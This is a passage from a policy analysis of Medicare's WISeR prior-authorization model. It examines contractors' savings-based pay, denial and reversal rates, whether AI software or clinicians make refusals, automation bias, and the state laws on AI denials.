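WISeR could repeat this problem, but its error rate may be quite different because it covers only 13 services and uses Medicare's published criteria. Doctors can resubmit a refused request but cannot appeal it before treatment, so many mistakes that would lead to an appeal in Medicare Advantage will lead to a resubmission under WISeR. Even if CMS reports few successful appeals, the contractors may have made many mistakes. The appeal figures will also omit patients who give up after one refusal, who are part of the drop that Neprash and Barnett measured.

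## Does the contractors' pay encourage denials?

A WISeR contractor earns money when it denies a request and nothing when it approves one. It keeps the money for a wrong denial unless the doctor gets the decision reversed. The contractors therefore have a financial reason to deny doubtful requests, mainly for expensive services. The denial rates published so far do not establish whether they act on it.

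### How CMS calculates the payment

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) offered contractors a percentage of the savings without specifying the percentage. The rate in CMS's guide for contractors is 25 percent. Critics have often put it at up to 20 percent, including EFF, as quoted by Courthouse News, and Terzo (2026) in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*. CMS changed the payment rules in December 2025, which may be why people still cite the lower figure.

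For a refused prior authorization request, CMS works out the payment in four steps:

1. It takes the average amount that Medicare paid in the state over the previous 12 months when a patient received the service. This "regional benchmark" includes most other services on the same day's bill but not the patient's share of the cost.
2. It reduces the benchmark by the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since those savings would have happened without WISeR.
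3. It takes 25 percent of what remains.
4. It pays the contractor 100, 95 or 90 percent of that amount, depending on the contractor's quality score.

For example, suppose the benchmark for a service is $1,000 and Medicare denied 3 percent of claims for it in 2025. The $1,000 is an illustrative figure, and the 3 percent comes from an example in CMS's request for applications. With a good quality score, the contractor would receive $1,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 × 1.00, or $242.50. What it finally keeps depends on what the doctor does next:

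| What happens | What the contractor receives |
| --- | --- |
| It approves the request | Nothing |
| It correctly refuses the request, and the refusal stands | $242.50 |
| It wrongly refuses the request, and nobody contests it | $242.50 |
| It wrongly refuses the request, then approves a resubmission sent within 120 days | Nothing |
| It wrongly refuses the request, and the doctor wins an appeal after treating the patient | Nothing; CMS takes back the $242.50 if it has already paid |

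These amounts do not include the contractor's own costs. If the doctor treats the patient first and the contractor then denies the claim, the calculation is nearly the same, but CMS starts from the actual claim amount instead of an average.

The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell described this arrangement as a "financial bonus for each claim they deny". That is nearly right, but contractors earn nothing for denials that doctors get reversed. "Bonus" also suggests that the contractors have other pay for the work. According to a question-and-answer sheet posted by Warren County, New Jersey, they earn money only if they reduce wasteful care.

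### When CMS pays for savings that did not happen

CMS's short summary, *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, says that a contractor receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request. The longer guide, however, treats a request as new if the doctor sends it 120 days or more after the first decision. If the contractor approves the new request, Medicare pays for the treatment, but the contractor apparently keeps its payment for the first refusal. If it refuses the new request, it can earn a second payment.

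A contractor could also be credited with a saving, and paid for it, when a patient is refused an injection but gets it from another doctor after months of looking. The guide counts a request as a resubmission only if the same provider sends it, so approving the second doctor's request would not cancel the payment for refusing the first.

The formula also doesn't account for the treatment a patient gets instead. Someone who is refused an injection may later need surgery or more pain medication, and CMS doesn't subtract those costs from the benchmark. CMS planned to watch for such changes in treatment when monitoring the quality of care, but its findings would not normally change the payment for an individual refusal.

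In other cases the formula undercounts the savings the contractors produce. If a doctor stops offering an unnecessary operation because she expects a refusal, Medicare saves money and the contractor receives nothing. The contractors can earn money only from requests and claims they review, so they have no direct financial reason to discourage doctors from submitting requests.

### What limits the gain from a wrong refusal

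CMS argues that the contractors have a reason to decide correctly the first time, because they pay for every review, including unlimited resubmissions. A denial also requires a clinician's time, while software can do much of the work for an approval.

The strength of this argument depends on the price of the service. Suppose a contractor refuses ten doubtful requests that it should have approved, and each refusal costs it $50 in staff time. Five doctors resubmit and win, at a cost of another $50 each. The other five give up. The contractor has spent $750, and its income depends on the benchmark:

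| Regional benchmark | Payment for each refusal that stands | Gain or loss on the ten requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $160 | $38.80 | Loss of $556 |
| $1,000 | $242.50 | Gain of $462.50 |
| $20,000 | $4,850 | Gain of $23,500 |

The staff costs and the share of doctors who give up are invented. The $160 is roughly what Medicare paid per session for the excess steroid injections that the inspector general found, though the benchmark is probably higher when a hospital gives the injection. With these numbers, a contractor would lose money by wrongly refusing cheap injections and make a lot by wrongly refusing expensive implants. So the incentive may be weak for many of the injections that make up much of the work, and strong for a smaller number of costly procedures.

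Skin substitutes could have been the most profitable service for contractors to refuse, since KFF found that they account for the vast majority of spending on the WISeR list. But CMS recalculates past payments at current prices when it sets the benchmark, so its cut to skin substitute prices also lowered the contractors' pay. Before subtracting the patient's share, a contractor would have earned about $2,060 for refusing a 20-square-centimeter piece at the old median price, and about $610 at the flat rate CMS proposed in 2025.

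#### The quality score

CMS scores each contractor on an audit of a sample of its decisions against Medicare's coverage rules and on measures such as how quickly it answers. A contractor that earns at least 85 percent of the available points keeps its full pay. One that earns 60 to 84 percent loses 5 percent of its pay, and one below 60 percent loses 10 percent.

These penalties are too small to remove the incentive. Suppose a contractor correctly refuses 1,000 requests at $242.50 each and earns $242,500. If it also wrongly refused 200 requests and nobody contested them, it would be paid for 1,200 refusals. Even with the worst quality score, which would lower the payment to $218.25 per refusal, it would earn $261,900, or $19,400 more. Reviewing the extra 200 requests at a cost of $50 each would use up about half of that gain.

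The penalty also applies equally to all of a contractor's payments, so CMS can impose it without finding each wrong denial. That would be a strength if the penalty were larger, because a contractor that could lose half its pay for poor accuracy would have a good reason to approve doubtful requests.

CMS has stronger powers outside the payment formula. It can withhold all payment, demand a plan to correct problems or end a contractor's participation. Losing a place in a six-year program would probably cost a company far more than it could gain from a few hundred wrong denials. But these powers deter wrong denials only if CMS detects them and is willing to act. CMS threatened to withhold money from Innovaccer in February, but for a late web portal rather than for wrong denials.

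### How Medicare pays its other reviewers

Claims administrators have no stake in the answer, because CMS pays them what the reviews cost, as GAO noted. Recovery Auditors and WISeR contractors both do:

| Reviewer | When it reviews | How CMS pays it | Does it gain from a wrong refusal that nobody contests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims administrator | Before or after treatment | Cost of the review | No |
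| Recovery Auditor | After Medicare has paid | Share of the overpayments | Yes |
| WISeR contractor | Before treatment, or before payment | Share of averted spending | Yes |

Doctors have less reason to challenge a WISeR contractor's refusal than a Recovery Auditor's demand for repayment, however. The auditor demands back a fee for work the doctor has already done. A WISeR refusal comes before the work, so the doctor has lost only the time she spent asking, and she may have other patients waiting. The patient has more to lose but can't resubmit the request. Wrong refusals are therefore more likely to go unchallenged under WISeR, which makes the same kind of pay riskier.

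The flat fee that hospitals and surgeons asked for would remove the contractors' financial reward for denying requests. CMS would still need audits, because a company paid a fixed fee makes more money by spending less on each review and so has less reason to do careful work.

### How often the contractors refuse requests

Public figures exist for only a few contractors. The Texas contractor, Cohere Health, initially approved 62 percent of requests and so refused at most 38 percent. In Washington, Virtix Health refused more requests than it approved in the first three months of 2026, according to EFF.

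Sources also disagree on the total number of refusals. EFF wrote in September that two contractors had refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months. In October, Terzo wrote that the same release of records showed 5,944 refusals by two contractors. EFF's figure comes from a March 30 status report, one of a set that EFF says claims administrators wrote. If Virtix is one of the two contractors, the other is probably Zyter in Arizona, because Noridian handles claims for both contractors' states.

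The lower total is more plausible. By Cantwell's count, only about 18,600 people in Washington received the listed services in all of 2024. Even allowing for Arizona's patients and for people who need several requests, 20,000 refusals in three months would be surprisingly many. If EFF misread the table, its statement about Virtix may be wrong too. However, the March 17 letter that Hanson described is separate evidence that something was unusual in Washington. In it, CMS told Virtix that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the program's guidance.

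Neither EFF nor Terzo breaks the refusals down by service. This is a serious gap because a contractor can earn many times as much for refusing an implant as for refusing an injection.

Other programs give some idea of what a normal rate looks like:

| Reviewer and period | Share of requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| Insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and Affordable Care Act plans, 2025 | 12 to 18 percent |
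| Claims administrators, fiscal year 2023 | Just over 25 percent |
| Cohere Health, Texas, early 2026 | Up to 38 percent at first |
| Virtix Health, Washington, January to March 2026 | More than half, according to EFF |

The insurers' figures come from a KFF analysis reported in News Radio 610's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026). PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* reports that the claims administrators approved just under 75 percent of 207,000 requests for certain hospital outpatient services.

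WISeR's denial rates look high beside those of the claims administrators and private insurers, but pay is not the only difference between the programs. The claims administrators gained nothing from denials and still turned down a quarter of requests. Some of the services they reviewed, such as eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, also have cosmetic uses that Medicare does not cover, so a fairly high rate is unsurprising. Private insurers generally benefit when they spend less on care, yet they denied a smaller share of requests than the claims administrators did. They review many more kinds of treatment, including routine ones that they nearly always approve. A company's financial interest in denying requests does not predict its denial rate very well across programs this different.

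### How many refusals doctors reverse

There is no public reversal rate for WISeR as a whole. CMS requires the contractors to report how often doctors resubmit requests and how often the answer changes, so it should have had nearly complete figures for the first quarter by August. Figures on appeals will take longer.

PYA reports that in the older outpatient program, doctors won about 25 percent of first-level appeals against claims administrators' refusals, almost always by supplying more documents. An audit found that the administrators had decided 99 percent of requests correctly.

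Reversals could be much more common under WISeR, since resubmitting a request is easier than appealing. A high reversal rate could mean that the contractors refused too much, or that doctors corrected their paperwork as CMS intended. The contractor loses its payment in both cases, so reversed refusals are poor evidence for critics' fear that the pay encourages denials. The refusals that nobody contests are more important, and the reversal rate doesn't count them.

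A contractor may profit from explaining its refusals badly. Virtix sent some doctors blank or incomplete letters, and Susan Stacey, a hospital executive in Spokane, said that familiar treatments had been refused under WISeR "with no explanation". Doctors who don't know what was missing are less likely to resubmit successfully, so more refusals stand. CMS has not accused Virtix of sending inadequate letters on purpose, and software trouble could explain them just as well. Still, the pay formula gives a contractor little reason to fix such a fault quickly.

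### Whether the pay explains the refusals

Several things other than the pay could have raised the early refusal rates. Before WISeR, doctors rarely had to prove that they followed the coverage rules, and some probably left out a pain score or a record of earlier treatment. The first-quarter figures also date from before partial approvals, so they count as refused some treatments that contractors would now approve. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, and if it was right, a careful reviewer would refuse many requests however it was paid.

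Two contractors made choices that seem to go against their financial interest, but neither choice proves much. Innovaccer planned to approve every prior authorization request until its software was ready, although it would earn nothing from those approvals, but it had few alternatives. Virtix set a lower bar for exempting doctors than CMS required, and a contractor can't earn money from refusing an exempt doctor's requests. But exemptions also save a company the cost of reviewing requests that it would mostly approve anyway. All six contractors are paid under the same formula, so the formula alone can't explain why one refuses many more requests than another, though it could encourage all of them to refuse more.

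The possible causes should leave different traces in the records:

| Main cause of refusals | What independent reviewers should find |
| --- | --- |
| Missing paperwork | Refusals that match the records, many of them reversed after better records arrive, and fewer refusals as doctors learn |
| Poor requests | Patients who did not meet the rules even with complete records |
| Bad review | Mistakes in both directions, including wrong approvals |
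| The pay | Mostly wrong refusals rather than wrong approvals, especially for expensive services and for doctors who seldom resubmit |

To see which pattern holds, clinicians from outside the companies could check a random sample of approvals and refusals without knowing what the contractor had decided. The sample has to include approvals because, if the clinicians checked only refusals, every mistake they found would be a wrong refusal, and they could not tell a biased reviewer from a careless one.

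In the six states, claims administrators still handle prior authorization for two billing codes for neck fusion, while the WISeR contractors review a third. CMS could start by having auditors compare the errors that the two kinds of company make on similar operations in the same state. But the companies also use different staff and software, so pay would not necessarily explain a difference in their errors.

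A cleaner test would keep the contractor and its software the same and change only the pay. CMS could choose some services at random in each state, pay a flat fee for reviewing them for six months, and then apply the flat fee to the other services instead. If the contractors wrongly refused more requests when they received a share of the savings, the pay would be the most likely reason. CMS has already amended the payment terms once, and it could do so again before the second agreement period in 2029.

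## Does the software or a clinician decide?

Software often approves requests without a clinician. When it can't approve a request, CMS requires a clinician to be involved before the contractor refuses it, and there is no good evidence that a contractor has let software refuse requests by itself. It is much harder to tell how much work those clinicians do, because a refusal made after half an hour of reading a patient's records could look the same from outside as one made by clicking to accept the software's conclusion.

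### What the contractors' software does

CMS requested applications from companies that use "enhanced technologies" and gave AI, machine learning and "algorithmic decision logic" as examples. Decision logic can be as simple as a rule that checks whether a patient has been in pain for four weeks. A software engineer at one of the contractors told Think Global Health, on condition of anonymity, that the AI works much like the text-analysis programs insurers have used for decades.

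Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, says it breaks each Medicare coverage policy into criteria, has clinicians check them and define the ambiguous terms, and trains its software on clinical cases. The software then compares a patient's records with the criteria. When it announced its partnership with CMS, Humata Health said the technology approves requests immediately but "can never deny them". A request that the software doesn't approve goes to a physician or nurse.

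Even if clinicians make every refusal, the company has some power because it defines the ambiguous terms in Medicare's coverage rules. For example, Medicare covers an epidural steroid injection only if the pain is severe enough to affect the patient's life. The company has to decide which words in a doctor's notes meet that condition, and the software then applies the same reading to every request in the state.

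Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, describes a similar division of work. A spokesperson told Medscape Medical News (2026) that its technology is "never used to deny care", and that board-certified clinicians review more complex cases within three days. The company adds in *Responsible real-time approvals*, a page for insurers, that its AI gathers and interprets clinical information. If Cohere uses it that way for WISeR, reviewers may rely partly on the software's interpretation of the records.

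Innovaccer planned to approve every request until its software was ready, so neither AI nor a clinician would have judged the first requests in Ohio.

CMS wants automatic approval "wherever possible", and it chose some services partly because software could approve them with little manual review. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata, told Think Global Health that the company approves 88 percent of Oklahoma requests immediately. A physician and nurse review the other 12 percent and approve many of those. Cohere said most requests sent through its online system get approval in real time, according to Texas Medicine Today's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*.

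If Friese's figure is right, nobody at Humata judges medical need in nearly nine out of ten cases. The software's mistakes in those cases would be wrong approvals, which don't delay care. But they would matter to CMS, because a contractor that automatically approved a lot of wasteful care would defeat the model's purpose.

### What the companies have not disclosed

In October, EFF published 66 companies' applications to join WISeR, including those of the six that CMS chose. CMS had asked applicants to describe their algorithms and training data, and to explain how they would check the software and manage any harm from automation.

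The applications are useful, but they describe what the companies proposed in July 2025, which may not match what they use now. CMS also asked each company how its tools would "uniquely meet the goals" of the model, so the applicants were promoting their tools as well as explaining them.

EFF had also requested any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system generates. Its inventory of the released records lists no results from such tests. Other important details also appear to be missing from the public record:

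- how often each company's software misreads a patient's records
- how certain the software must be before it approves a request
- whether reviewers see the software's conclusion before they read the records
- how much the software has changed since January

If a company sets a high certainty threshold for software approvals, more requests go to clinicians, whose time costs money. A lower threshold lets the software approve more requests that don't meet Medicare's rules.

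### What CMS requires of the clinician

CMS says in its FAQ that non-affirmations "cannot be performed solely by technology". It applies the same principle to claims that a contractor reviews after treatment. The agency says on its main page about the model that licensed clinicians determine "all recommendations for non-payment", as quoted in The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026).

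CMS says in some passages that a clinician must "review" each non-affirmation, and in others that the clinician makes it. A company could satisfy the first, weaker wording by having software propose a refusal and a nurse confirm it. The second suggests the clinician should reach a conclusion independently. CMS spokesperson Alexx Pons used the weaker wording in KFF Health News' *AI Will Soon Have a Say in Approving or Denying Medicare Treatments*, promising that a "qualified human clinician" would review each request before any denial.

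The clinician needs a license and relevant expertise but does not have to be a doctor. Friese told HFMA, a healthcare finance association, that "a physician or nurse" looks at the requests Humata's software can't clear. Senator Crapo told the Senate that board-certified clinicians make the final decision. The rule doesn't require board certification, although Cohere says its reviewers have it.

The requirement also doesn't cover dismissals for missing or invalid details, so software could presumably issue those alone. That seems reasonable for a mistyped Medicare number, but the patient still has to wait while the doctor's office corrects it.

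### Whether AI "denies" care

Some Democrats have described the model as if the software made the refusals. The Senate Finance Committee's press release on the first resolution called the model "Trump AI Care Denial", and Murray's office wrote that an "A.I.-driven program" was overruling Washington doctors. Some patients understand it the same way. Keith Magnuson, a Seattle man whose steroid injection the contractor refused three times, told BBC Science Focus that he learned after the third that AI had made the decision.

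If no clinician looked at Magnuson's requests, the contractor broke CMS's rule three times. But a clinician may have signed refusals that the software suggested, or someone may have loosely told Magnuson that "AI" was reviewing his case. His account is a good reason to check the records, but it doesn't establish that the software decided alone.

The evidence supports the claim that companies using AI refuse to approve some care. Wyden came close to this claim in the July debate when he said that "AI companies" delay and deny care. The broader claim that "AI denies care" would require evidence of refusals that no clinician considered.

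But Friese's account understates the software's role. He told HFMA that "the only thing the algorithm can do is say, 'yes'" and that other requests come back as "not sure". Humata's workflow labels a request that the software doesn't approve as an AI non-affirmation awaiting human review, which sounds more like a provisional no. The software also determines which patients wait for a clinician, so it can delay care even if it can't refuse it.

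The anonymous engineer claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions. This conflicts with CMS's documents and with GAO's finding that the model transfers decisions to the contractors. One unnamed person's claim is not enough to outweigh those sources.

### How a human review can become a formality

Insurers make much the same promise as CMS. In an industry survey described in Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?*, every health plan that responded said it doesn't use AI to deny care on medical grounds without a clinician's review. Amy Killelea, who studies health insurance at Georgetown University, told KFF Health News there was "a little bit of ambiguity" about what counts as meaningful human review.

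#### Too little time

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each payment request they reviewed over two months. Cigna told KFF Health News that the process used simple software rather than AI, covered common and relatively cheap tests and treatments, and was not used for prior authorization.

Cigna's system was therefore different from WISeR's. Still, the case shows that a doctor can be formally responsible for a decision without having time to consider it. Suppose Humata receives 1,000 requests and sends 120 to its clinicians. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 30 hours. At Cigna's pace, one person could finish all 120 in less than two and a half minutes, which is too little time to check imaging, pain scores and past treatments.

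WISeR contractors pay for the clinicians' time, so they have a financial reason to keep reviews short. CMS also presses them to answer quickly. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a September client alert from the law firm Parker Poe, reports that CMS ordered Virtix Health to submit a corrective action plan after the company missed the 72-hour limit. Enforcing that limit benefits patients, but a company that has fallen behind can catch up by hiring more reviewers or by giving each case less attention.

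Given the denial patterns that Hanson reported, CMS has reason to check Virtix's accuracy as well as its speed.

#### Seeing the computer's answer first

People often give too much weight to a computer's recommendation, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. To measure it, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms alongside suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023).

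The most experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell further, from about 80 percent to 20 percent.

WISeR reviewers instead compare records with written criteria, which may make the software's mistakes easier to spot than mistakes about a faint shadow on an image. But if the software reports that it found no pain score, a hurried nurse may not search 60 pages of notes to see whether it missed one. It could therefore matter a lot whether reviewers see the software's findings before or after they read the records.

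#### Targets that discourage disagreement

The best-known dispute about insurers' algorithms concerns nH Predict, a program that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used for Medicare Advantage patients. It compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long she will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. Under that target, an employee who often disagrees with the software performs poorly, even if the company calls the prediction a guide.

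In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company used a tool called nH Predict to override doctors, and that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth said the tool did not make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. They had pointed out that the plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. The ruling did not decide whether UnitedHealth had broken that promise.

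Humana and other insurers have faced similar lawsuits, according to Stateline. UnitedHealth told the news service that a board of clinicians, scientists and other experts reviews its AI for accuracy and fairness. Such a board can't tell from testing the AI whether an individual reviewer feels free to overrule the software.

There is no public evidence that WISeR contractors have set targets like naviHealth's. According to The Dispute Index, EFF is concerned that reviewers may lack the time and authority to override the software. The question of authority is more pressing because a contractor loses a possible payment when its clinician approves a request that the software flagged.

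#### Signs of disagreement in Texas

One set of figures suggests that clinicians may often overrule the software. Think Global Health reported that, according to EFF's lawsuit, the Texas contractor approved 62 percent of requests, and 84 percent after human review.

If the 62 percent were automatic approvals, the software approved 620 of every 1,000 requests and passed 380 to clinicians, who approved 220 (58 percent). In that case, the clinicians were not simply refusing whatever the software had not approved. The final refusal rate would be 16 percent, within the range that KFF found for private insurers.

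But other accounts describe 62 percent as the share that Cohere approved the first time. If so, the rise to 84 percent might come from doctors resubmitting requests with better records, and the figures would not show whether clinicians disagreed with the software. Cohere could clear this up by publishing how many requests its software approves and what happens to the rest.

### State laws and why they don't apply

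*WISeR Under Scrutiny*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that a growing number of state laws push health plans to show that AI complements human judgment. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary and bars AI from denying care as medically unnecessary.

Arizona and Texas, two of the WISeR states, have passed laws that seem stricter than CMS's rule, which does not clearly forbid clinicians from relying on the software's conclusion. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial made on medical grounds and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars companies that review care for insurers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part.

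These laws regulate private insurance, but traditional Medicare is a federal program. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and a state generally can't regulate how the federal government runs its own programs. That protection can extend to contractors doing the government's work. CMS tells WISeR contractors to follow "applicable" state laws on matters such as privacy, but that instruction doesn't make state insurance laws apply to traditional Medicare. States have only slightly more power over Medicare Advantage, because Congress has displaced most state rules for those plans.

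Cohere would have to follow the Texas law when it reviews requests for a private insurer in the state, but probably not when it reviews them for WISeR.

CMS could remove most of this difference without waiting for Congress by amending its contractor agreements to require, as Arizona does, that clinicians reach their own conclusions. Landsman's Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act would go much further.

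### What would settle the question

Three kinds of data would show whether the clinicians' reviews are real. CMS has promised to collect only one of them:

| Evidence | Does CMS collect it? | Is it public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time a clinician spends on each refusal | Not on its published list of measures | No |
| How often clinicians approve requests that the software would not | Not on its published list of measures | No |
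| Error rate, judged by people outside the company | Yes, through audits of the contractors' decisions | CMS does not appear to have published results |

The list in the request for applications is open-ended, so CMS may also be collecting data it doesn't list, including the figures on clinicians' time and decisions that the American Hospital Association requested. CMS does collect the time from request to decision, but that measures the patient's wait, which could be two days even if a nurse spends only ten seconds reviewing the request.

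If clinicians rarely overruled the software, it might have been accurate, or they might have trusted it too much. Independently measured error rates are the best way to tell which, so the audit results are the most important figures for CMS to release.

CMS could have WISeR refusals checked the way the health department's inspector general checked denials in Medicare Advantage. In a 2022 report cited by Undark, the inspector general found that more than one in ten of those denials involved care that apparently met Medicare's coverage rules.

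CMS could also test the reviewers directly. It could take old requests that independent doctors agree should be approved, label some as failed by the software, and mix them into the clinicians' ordinary work. Reviewers who read the records should still approve most of the mislabeled requests, so frequent refusals would suggest that they were following the software. No patient would be waiting for these decisions because the requests would be old.
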